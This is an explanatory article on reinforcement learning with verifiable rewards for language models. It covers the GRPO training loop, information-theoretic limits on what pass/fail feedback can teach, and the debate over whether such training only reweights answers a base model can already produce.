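# How much a self-improving AI system can learn from pass/fail feedback

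## How a model learns from a pass/fail check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a task, the program marks the attempt pass or fail, and training adjusts the model to make passing attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 most open reasoning models (models that write out their working at length before they answer) relied on RLVR.

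No person has to mark the attempts, so RLVR can use millions of them. That makes it an obvious candidate for AI that improves itself. But the feedback contains very little information, since an attempt thousands of words long gets only a single pass or fail.

### The training loop

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model given the same prompt twice will therefore usually write two different answers, and RLVR depends on that variation. One round goes like this:

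1. The training software picks a task from a stock of tasks and gives it to the model as a prompt.
2. The model writes several separate attempts.
3. A verifier, the program that does the marking, gives each attempt a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. One complete attempt, from prompt to verdict, is an episode.
4. An optimiser changes the weights slightly, so that the passing attempts become likelier and the failing ones rarer.

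The next round starts from the changed weights, so the attempts come from a slightly different model each time.

DeepSeek's run for a model called R1-Zero gives an idea of the scale. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, which makes 512 episodes, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million episodes. Over that time the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The reward was not a pure pass/fail mark. DeepSeek added a second reward of equal weight for putting the working and the answer inside the right tags.)

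The verifier's method depends on the task. For GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* extracts the last number from the model's answer and compares it with a stored solution. For programming contests, DeepSeek compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases. Verifiers can also check work on whole software projects. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a task consists of a code repository, a description of a problem with it and an executable check. The model may read files and edit code for many steps before the check runs on its final patch. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, is a stricter verifier. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) score a whole proof 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Lean needs only a formal statement of the theorem,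 not a stored solution.

### What the model has learned before the loop starts

RLVR has nothing to reinforce if the model never passes, so it starts from a model that has already learned a good deal, mostly through next-token pretraining. In pretraining, the model computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in a huge body of text. The training software then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, so every token in the text provides a right answer to learn from.

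Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same procedure on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as solutions written by experts, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. It restored the stage for the final R1 model, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

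AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, went through all the stages. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and that SFT used around 300,000 examples of a single proof step, all from proofs written by people. The system began to learn from its own proof attempts only after these two stages. Its reward differs slightly from plain RLVR because it subtracts one point for each proof step, so shorter proofs score higher.

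Below, "base model" means the model just before reinforcement learning begins, whether or not it has been through SFT.

### From verdicts to weights

The verifier is an ordinary program, and a 0 contains no hint about which weights to change. The policy gradient, a standard technique of reinforcement learning, gets around this by working only with the model's own probabilities. (The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to write.) For any attempt the model has made, the training software can calculate which small change in the weights would make that same attempt more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction if the attempt did better than expected and in the opposite direction if it did worse. In symbols, with p for the pass rate (the probability that one attempt passes), R for the verdict and π(y) for the probability of writing attempt y:

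∇p = average over attempts of (R − b) × ∇ log π(y)

The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The formula uses marked attempts to estimate how to raise the pass rate. The baseline, b, is the "expected" result. Any fixed baseline leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because the model's probabilities always sum to one and it cannot make all its answers more likely at once. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

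When b is zero, failing attempts contribute nothing to the update, so it becomes a step of SFT on the model's own passing answers. It differs from ordinary SFT only in that the model wrote the examples itself.

A common baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts and scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives that attempt's advantage, which is 0.75 for the pass and −0.25 for each failure. The optimiser pushes the probability of the passing attempt up three times as hard as it pushes the probability of each failing attempt down. It applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so a clever step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure, at least until other attempts correct this.

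If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the verdicts contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all four pass, so the model learns from the verdicts on a task only when the group contains both passes and failures.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which in the example turns 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this division changes only how much a task counts relative to others. The update for a single task still moves the model away from the average failing attempt and towards the average passing one. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, and recent recipes such as *Rufus-Air* (2026) do the same with groups of 16.

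Groups with no contrast, where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, are common. If a model passes a task with probability p, Bay and Yearick put the probability of such a group at p^G + (1 − p)^G for G attempts. For a task the model passes 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time. Using solve rates measured on real attempts at the 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset, they found that 44% of groups of eight would have no contrast, so a large share of the computation would go to attempts that teach the model nothing.

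### Which parts people still supply

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a self-improving model. The process must run without continuing human annotation or correction, though it may use external verifiers, and each round must build on the results of the last. RLVR meets both conditions while it is running, because the model trains on its own attempts and the improved model generates the next batch of attempts.

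People wrote most of the text the base model was trained on, and they also choose the tasks and supply the answer keys or tests. The training mixture in *Tulu 3* had 29,946 prompts, each with a way of checking the answer, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) still describes the usual training set as human-curated. This work is expensive for leading AI companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, which are tasks packaged with the software needed to attempt and mark them.

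Some of this can be automated too. *ReSyn* (2026) runs the loop on synthetic tasks paired with verifiers. For AlphaProof, a language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million formal ones, which multiplied the human supply but did not fully replace it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator from systems that also rewrite the evaluator. Nearly all the work it found is of the first kind, with people auditing the results and deciding what to deploy. RLVR with a fixed verifier is also of the first kind.

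### Pass rates and coverage

A model can improve in two senses. It may succeed more often on problems it could already solve now and then, or it may solve problems that were out of its reach. A measure called pass@k helps to tell these apart. For one problem, it is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.01, the model has a 1% chance of success with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. A problem the model almost always fails on a single try may well be solvable if someone can sample and check a few hundred answers.

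For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the set, and it estimates the model's coverage, the share of problems it can solve within k attempts. Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different coverage. A model that passes every problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. A model that passes half the problems 2% of the time and never passes the other half also has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is only about 50%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made comparing base and trained models at large k the standard way to test whether RLVR adds abilities.

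### Measuring information in bits

Arguments about how much a pass/fail verdict can teach a model use terms from information theory, starting with surprisal. An outcome with probability q has a surprisal of −log₂ q bits, so a one-in-eight outcome has a surprisal of 3 bits. Pretraining and SFT can both be described as lowering the average surprisal of the next token.

Entropy is the expected surprisal of an outcome, H = −Σ q log₂ q, where the sum is over the possible outcomes and q is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Any outcome with two possibilities, such as a pass/fail verdict, has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

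Mutual information measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. For example, the suit of a card drawn from a full pack has 2 bits of entropy. Learning the card's colour leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit, so colour and suit share 1 bit of mutual information.

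KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

If a model used to spread its answers evenly over eight possibilities and now always gives one of them, its KL divergence from the old model is 3 bits. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if the new model gives any probability to an answer that had zero probability under the old one. RLVR often includes a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to a reference version of itself. DeepSeek set this penalty very low for R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

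The data processing inequality connects these quantities to learning. It states that processing cannot add information about a source. If Z is computed from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Someone who has heard only that the card is red can write pages of analysis about it, but those pages will contain at most 1 bit of information about the suit.

How much can pass/fail feedback teach a model beyond what its base model already knew? One answer is too little, because each episode supplies at most one bit of information and often much less. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only increases how often the model gives correct answers that the base model could already produce. A more optimistic answer is that a few well-targeted bits are enough, because a model that already knows a great deal may need very little feedback to learn something new and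 useful.

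## The view that pass/fail reward supplies too little information

Two pieces from autumn 2025 made the argument about bits well known. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that reinforcement learning should need to change only a small number of weights, because each episode teaches a model only about one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar arithmetic in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. AI companies were shifting their effort from pretraining, which supplies some information with every token, to reinforcement learning, which supplies one bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. Ord thought this could limit how much reinforcement learning achieves.

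The one-bit ceiling is a theorem with a short proof. Its consequences for AI training are more debatable.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a model trains against a verifier whose marking rule is unknown at the start, such as a hidden set of answer keys. Call the rule V. Four things determine the weights at the end of the run, Wₙ:

- the starting weights, W₀
- the prompts, X
- the random numbers, U, that the software uses to sample attempts and shuffle the data
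- the verdicts, R₁ to Rₙ, one for each of n episodes

Anyone who had all four could rerun the training and get exactly the same final weights. So once W₀, X and U are known, the final weights depend only on the verdicts, and the data processing inequality gives

I(Wₙ; V | W₀, X, U) ≤ I(R₁…Rₙ; V | W₀, X, U) ≤ H(R₁…Rₙ | W₀, X, U)

The upright bar means "given". The second inequality holds because the verdicts cannot share more information with V than they contain. The entropy of a whole series of verdicts is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

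H(R₁…Rₙ | W₀, X, U) = Σ H(Rᵢ | R₁…Rᵢ₋₁, W₀, X, U) ≤ n

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one verdict, given the attempt and every earlier verdict. No term can exceed 1 bit, so n episodes can put at most n bits about V into the weights. The bound does not depend on the length of the attempts or the size of the model.

The proof assumes that V can affect the weights only through the verdicts. The random numbers must be independent of V, as they are with any ordinary generator. The prompts and starting weights may contain clues about V, but the bound counts only what training adds to those clues. If the software chooses later prompts based on how training is going, it must use only the verdicts to do so. The bound fails if the model reads error messages or test output while it works, because these can carry information about V that the final verdict does not. This is common in training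 on software tasks. The bound also fails if engineers run the training several times and keep the version that does best on some other test.

Thinking Machines Lab derives a slightly looser result by looking at a single update, which is a direction multiplied by an advantage. Once the history of the run is known, the direction does not depend on V, so the update can carry no more information about V than the entropy of the advantage, a small constant. This constant can exceed one bit because a group baseline mixes in the verdicts on other attempts. In a group of four, one attempt's advantage can take seven values, with an entropy of up to 2.8 bits. But all four advantages are computed from the same four verdicts, so together they carry at most 4 bits, or one per episode.

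Thinking Machines Lab also warns that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that trained the model to predict its observations during an episode could learn much more from each episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) applies the same kind of accounting to reinforcement learning beyond RLVR and examines what information any learning agent should seek and retain.

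### Most verdicts carry less than a bit

One bit is the best case. If the learner's forecast is that an attempt will pass with probability p, the entropy of the verdict is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table compares this with the surprisal of the right answer, for a task with only one right answer, to which the model gives probability p.

| Pass rate (p) | Average bits from a verdict, h(p) | Episodes per bit | Bits from being shown the answer, −log₂ p |
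|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 5,500 | 16.6 |

The bottom row roughly describes an untrained model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Pretraining gives the model the right token immediately, which provides 16.6 bits of information. With pass/fail marking, the model would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of at least one pass. Pass/fail training therefore works far better on a model that has already learned a lot by other means.

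Very easy tasks are as uninformative as very hard ones. At a pass rate of 99%, a verdict carries only 0.08 bits, as it does at 1%. Ord points out that this could make it hard to train models to be more than 99% reliable, which many practical uses require.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how much this matters in real training. The researchers worked with groups of eight attempts, where the verdicts carry 1 bit per attempt when four of the eight pass, 0.81 bits when two pass and 0.54 bits when one passes. They pushed lopsided groups towards an even split by restarting attempts partway through an earlier success or failure. On a benchmark of software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the ordinary method's best score after 66 hours instead of 133. Part of the saving came from not generating the replayed text again.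 Other measures of the training signal, such as the number of pass–fail pairs in a group, also peak at a pass rate of one half, so entropy may not fully explain the result.

The formula h(p) applies only when the learner's forecast of success equals p. Suppose a model passes half the time, and all its failures are attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Anyone who reads the attempts can predict every verdict, so the verdicts carry no information, even though h(0.5) is 1. The forecast can also be wrong. If the learner forecasts 50% for a task that the model passes 1% of the time, every verdict at first has a surprisal of 1 bit. Much of that is information about how hard the task is, and this part falls toward zero as the forecast improves. In the policy gradient, the baseline b serves as the forecast.

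Comparing h(p) with −log₂ p also becomes misleading once p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the comparison gives 0.47 bits for the verdict and only 0.15 for the answer, even though the answer must provide at least as much information, because anyone who has it can work out the verdict. The mismatch arises because h(p) averages over both passes and failures, while −log₂ p covers only the case in which this particular answer is right. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these probabilities are accurate, seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while a verdict on one sampled guess provides 0.91.

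A more pessimistic version of the argument assumes that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that starts at a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 then needs five such rises, and each verdict carries a decent fraction of a bit only during the last. This assumption is doubtful because it comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction loss falls as computation grows, and pass rates on hard tasks may not follow the same pattern. Developers can also avoid much of the training at low pass rates by starting with easier tasks or, in games, by using self-play, where an equally strong opponent keeps the pass rate near one half.

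### How many bits a whole run supplies

The totals for real training runs are small. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 5.3 million episodes, which come to 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. If pretraining supplies 3 bits per token, a model gets those 5.3 million bits from 1.8 million tokens of text, or about a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's score on the AIME contest rose by 62 percentage points during that run.

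The strict upper limit is a little higher for R1-Zero because DeepSeek also rewarded it for using the right tags. If that reward was also all-or-nothing, the sum of the two rewards could take three values, which can carry up to 1.58 bits. The actual total was probably well below 5.3 million bits, since few tasks would have stayed at a pass rate of exactly one half.

Counts like these led Thinking Machines Lab to predict that a very small set of added weights could absorb everything such a run teaches.

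### Bits per token and per unit of computation

Ord wanted to know how much a model can learn for a given amount of computation. That depends on how many episodes the computation pays for and how many bits each episode supplies:

bits per unit of computation = episodes per unit of computation × bits per episode

Ord estimates that a completely untrained model can gain at most about 16 bits from each token in pretraining, enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining the model can also predict a good deal from the context, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits per token.

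The main unknown for reinforcement learning is the length of an episode, which the leading companies rarely publish. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a conservative length for an episode of long reasoning, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

Episodes of independent work on a computer can be far longer. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens of input and output for each task in one of its test suites. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a typical attempt would produce 1 million tokens, so training on such tasks would supply at most 0.000001 bits per token. The figure falls as tasks get longer. Ord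 cites Steve Newman's remark that a model training on month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

These figures imply that pretraining, at 3 bits per token, supplies 30,000 times as much information per token as the shorter episodes and 3 million times as much as the longer ones. Ord gives a rounder range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

The figure of 3 bits per token is the weakest part of the calculation. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters (weights) and to have trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, GPT-4 would have room for 3 bits per token. But a network cannot fill all of that storage with what it learns. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.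 That would leave GPT-4 room for only 0.36 bits per token, so the check does not really support Ord's figure. Using 0.36 instead of 3 reduces the advantage of pretraining, but it is still a factor of about 3,600 for the shorter episodes and 360,000 for the longer ones.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. According to Thinking Machines Lab, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. RLVR has to do both, so each token takes about a third more arithmetic than in pretraining. The difference in running time is larger, because software can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate an attempt one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the computation spent generating attempts as a further disadvantage, in addition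 to the small amount of information in the reward. Low pass rates reduce the information per token further. A 10,000-token episode on a task the model passes 1% of the time supplies about 0.000008 bits per token.

### Rare successes

One objection to the one-bit ceiling is that some passes are more informative than others. If a model passes a task once in a million attempts, that pass has a surprisal of about 20 bits and should change the model more than a pass on an easy task does.

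The entropy formula already accounts for this. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a failure carries 0.014. Weighting each by how often it happens gives 0.066 + 0.014, which is the 0.08 in the table. A lucky run can get many bits from a single episode, but the ceiling limits the average over many episodes.

Collecting the rare passes for supervised fine-tuning does not get around the limit, because the model still needs 100 attempts on average to find a solution to the task with a 1% pass rate. An expert's solution gives the model at least 6.6 bits without any attempts.

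GRPO also does not scale its update to how rare a pass really is. When one attempt in a group of 16 passes, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is about 3.9, whether the model's real pass rate is one in 16 or one in a million.

### One verdict, billions of weights

Another objection is that the update seems too large to carry only one bit of information. The gradient contains a number for every weight in the model, so a single verdict can shift billions of weights.

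The training software can calculate almost all of an update before the verdict arrives, because the direction ∇ log π(y) depends only on the model and its attempt y. With a fixed baseline b, the verdict then determines which of two updates is applied, (1 − b) ∇ log π(y) for a pass or −b ∇ log π(y) for a failure. Since both options are already known, the verdict adds at most one bit of information.

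Apart from the pass/fail verdict, everything in the update comes from the model's own sample. An attempt contains thousands of random choices of wording and method, all of which affect the weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that without the verdicts, these choices contain no useful signal about how to do the task better. They count the useful information in k attempts at a prompt as k times the entropy of one verdict, and treat the rest as noise. Over many attempts the noise tends to cancel out, while training repeatedly reinforces any feature of the text that correlates with passing.

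This averaging lets training reward particular steps even though the verifier marks only whole attempts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) measures how far an attempt still has to go as −log p, where p is the chance of passing from that point on. A step that raises the chance from 25% to 50% therefore supplies one bit. On average, the policy gradient credits each token with the change in p it causes, which is 0.25 in this example. Training has to estimate that change from the verdicts on many attempts, because a single verdict is not enough to measure it. Crediting individual tokens therefore does not raise the information ceiling for the run as a whole.

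### Groups of attempts

The verdicts on a group of K attempts at the same task can carry up to K bits of information. The optimiser makes the particular attempts that passed more likely, so it matters which ones passed as well as how many. Eight verdicts, for example, can form 256 different patterns, which can carry up to 8 bits. If the verdicts are independent, their entropies add up to K × h(p). One common figure for the maximum, log₂(K + 1) bits, or about 3.2 bits for eight attempts, is too low because it accounts only for the number of passes, which can be anything from 0 to K.

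The smaller figure is correct for a common type of task, in which a problem has a single right answer and the verifier checks only the final answer. Attempts that reach the same answer then get the same verdict, and at most one of the different answers can pass. Even if all eight attempts give different answers, only nine patterns of verdicts are possible, because either one of the eight passes or none does.

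This makes Thinking Machines Lab's total of 320,000 bits for MATH look too high. If each problem has one right answer, 32 attempts can reveal at most log₂ 33, or about 5, bits about that answer. The whole run could then supply only about 50,000 bits about the answer key. The answers themselves also limit how much can be learned. In the AIME contest, they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each contains less than 10 bits, however many attempts are made. Writing a program or a proof is different because many different attempts can pass.

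### How close training gets to the ceiling

A ceiling limits how much a model can learn, but the model may learn far less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this difference by planting secrets in training data. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to answer questions about made-up personnel records. Most prompts included the record containing the answer. The prompts for the secrets contained only a question, such as what a certain user's code was, so the model had no way to work out the answer.

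Researchers trained one set of models with SFT, which showed them the answers, and another with GRPO, which only marked their guesses right or wrong. The SFT models stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones. The GRPO models stored none of either. They never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly, so they never received a reward for one.

The two-digit secrets, which contain 6.6 bits each, are more revealing. When a secret appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses at it during training, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. That is easily enough feedback to identify a two-digit number. Someone who kept a list of wrong guesses would need at most 99 different ones, and one correct guess would identify the number immediately. Yet the average surprisal of the right answer fell only from 9.1 bits to 8.9. Even for the secret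 that the model guessed correctly ten times, it fell by only 0.48 bits.

GRPO therefore made poor use of the verdicts it had. It was far below the ceiling, so the ceiling cannot explain why it failed on the two-digit secrets. On three-digit addition, which the model got right 77% of the time before training, GRPO stored some information about particular examples. Tan and colleagues estimated this at about 57 bits over 2,000 examples, compared with about 193 for SFT, although both methods reached roughly the same accuracy. These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks, and a larger model might make better use of its verdicts.

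Ord notes that a model may not absorb all the information available to it, so pretraining's higher ceiling does not prove that a model learns more from it. But for the two methods to teach the same amount on million-token episodes, pretraining would have to teach less than one bit per million tokens. For GPT-4, that would be less than one bit for every 100,000 parameters, which is hard to believe because language models can store several bits in each parameter.

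Ord also accepts that a verifier could give partial credit. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use. Ord concedes that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first appears, but still expects a millionfold difference to have practical effects, mainly on how broadly models improve.

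## The view that reward only reweights what the model can already do

Even if pass/fail verdicts carried plenty of information, they might still teach a model little new. The verifier marks only answers the model writes, so training can make those answers more or less common but has no direct way to supply a different one. On this view, reinforcement learning can turn a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts into one that solves it nearly every time, but it doesn't help with a problem the model never solves.

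The idea has a precise mathematical form, which holds up well for one prompt at a time. It is less clear how much this implies for a network trained on thousands of related prompts.

### The filtered model

For a single prompt, let a(y) be the probability that the base model writes answer y, meaning the whole text with its working, and let v(y) be the verdict, 1 or 0. With a KL penalty to hold it near the base model, training looks for the distribution q that maximises

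J(q) = E_q[v(y)] − β D(q‖a)

The first term is the pass rate under q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the solution, which starts from this distribution:

q_β(y) = a(y) exp(v(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives v(y) = β[log q_β(y) − log a(y) + log Z]. Once this replaces v(y) in J, the terms in a(y) cancel and leave

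J(q) = β log Z − β D(q‖q_β)

The first term does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so q_β is the one best solution. (These formulas use natural logarithms. With KL divergence in bits, 2 would take the place of e.)

The factor exp(v(y)/β) is the same for every passing answer, and it is 1 for every failing answer. The optimum therefore raises all the passing answers in proportion. As β shrinks towards zero, the factor grows without limit and the failing answers lose their share. What remains is the filtered model, the base model restricted to answers that pass:

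q\*(y) = a(y)/p if y passes, and 0 if it fails

Here p is the base model's pass rate. Suppose the base model has three correct answers to a problem and passes 1% of the time:

| Answer | Base model | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Second correct answer | 0.0015 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Third correct answer | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
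| All failing answers | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0 |

The pass rate rises from 1% to 60% and then to 100%, but the first answer stays 16 times as likely as the third.

The filtered model is also the smallest change that removes all failures. For any distribution q that always passes,

D(q‖a) = D(q‖q\*) + log₂(1/p)

so the distance from the base model is at least log₂(1/p), and only the filtered model achieves it. In the example this is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Always giving the third answer would take 11 bits. The surprisal of a pass at a 1% pass rate is also 6.6 bits, but the figure here measures how far the model's behaviour moves, which is not the same as how much information the verdicts supplied.

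Anyone with the base model and the verifier can sample from the filtered model without training, by drawing answers from the base model until one passes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method. The number of attempts it needs depends on how much more likely an answer is under the filtered model than under the base model. In the example the ratio is 100, so a success takes 100 attempts on average. Ideal training would save the user those attempts, a large practical gain, but it would not make any new answers possible.

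In this idealised picture, replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, would not change the distribution that training approaches. If training reaches the optimum and then restarts with that optimum as the new reference, it multiplies the odds of a passing answer by the same factor again, which has the same effect as halving β.

### Ties and the loss of diversity

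Without the penalty, the objective is the pass rate, and every distribution that always passes scores 1. A model that gives only the first answer in the example scores the same as one that gives all three in their original proportions. Dymetman points out that the reward alone provides no reason to prefer the filtered model to any of the infinitely many others with the same score. This matters in practice because some recent training recipes drop the penalty.

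The policy gradient does not treat the tied solutions evenly. Imagine a model that stores a separate adjustable score for each complete answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the function that language models use for tokens. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. For such a model, the gradient raises the score of a passing answer y at a rate proportional to

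π(y) × (1 − p)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and p is now the current pass rate. In the example, the first answer's score starts out rising 16 times as fast as the third's, and the gap between them keeps growing. With all the failures lumped together as a fourth answer, about 97% of the passing attempts are the first answer by the time the pass rate reaches 50%. In the filtered model the figure is 80%. With further training, the first answer takes over completely. Real networks do not store a separate score for each answer, so they need not follow this path, but it shows how diversity can collapse even though the reward does not favour collapse.

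A KL penalty discourages this loss of diversity, but Dymetman argues that a weak one may not prevent it. A model that writes one token at a time can easily learn to repeat a single memorised answer. To match the filtered model, it must get the proportions right at every point where the possible answers branch, which some networks cannot do at all. When a network cannot reach the ideal solution and the penalty's weight β is small, a small gain in pass rate outweighs a large loss of diversity.

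Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model whose 27 possible answers are each three tokens long. An answer passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine answers. The model chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot compare the first and last directly. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three answers whose tokens were all identical. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six passing answers whose tokens were not all identical, which the trained model almost never produced.

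That diversity was hard to achieve, though. The version of this model closest to the filtered model, by one standard measure, passed only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. A more capable version, which could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when training used a very weak penalty from the start. It collapsed much less when training started from a solution reached under a stronger penalty. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

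This collapse does not explain why some trained models have lower pass@k than their base models at large k. A model that always gives the same correct answer passes every time, so losing the alternatives does not lower pass@k on that prompt. Coverage falls only if the pass rate on some prompt falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Invisible Leash?* that the reweighting itself could make rare correct answers even less likely, but the formula for q_β rules this out, since it makes every passing answer more likely. The loss must have another cause. For example, a model may settle on a wrong answer before it has sampled a right one, or habits it learns on one prompt may displace a method that another prompt needs.

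The ideal optimum can have higher entropy than the base model, although *On the Limits of RLVR*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes falling entropy as a systematic effect of RLVR. If every failure in the example were the same wrong answer, the base model's entropy would be only 0.09 bits, and the filtered model's would be 0.88 bits.

### Answers the model never samples

For a given prompt, a model's support is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues argue that RLVR cannot enlarge this set. An answer with a probability of zero never appears among the attempts, so the verifier never rewards it, and its probability stays at zero after every update. *On the Limits of RLVR* concludes that RLVR is a "conservative reweighting mechanism" and does not create new ways of reasoning. Wu and colleagues are more cautious and write in their subtitle that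 RLVR "may or may not" escape its origin.

The argument about exact zeros proves very little about language models, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every correct answer is therefore in the model's support from the start and stays there. (Rounding can produce a true zero, as can software that excludes unlikely tokens during sampling.) In this strict sense, any language model is a reweighting of any other with the same vocabulary, even one that has just learned from thousands of expert solutions. Saying that RLVR "only reweights" is informative only if we also specify a limit on how much sampling is possible.

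The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that an answer's probability changes only when the model samples that answer. A network computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same weights, so an update based on one answer changes the probabilities of the others too.

Wu and colleagues therefore define a second, more practical kind of support, which contains the correct answers whose probability is above a small threshold ε. An answer below ε is unlikely to turn up in the available number of attempts.

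The third answer in the example has a probability of 0.0005, so by the pass@k formula, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.8% chance of including it. About 6,000 attempts are enough for a 95% chance, and a large training run can easily make that many. But if an answer had a probability of 10⁻¹², and DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million episodes of its R1-Zero run on that one prompt without the probability changing, the chance of seeing the answer even once would have been about 1 in 190,000.

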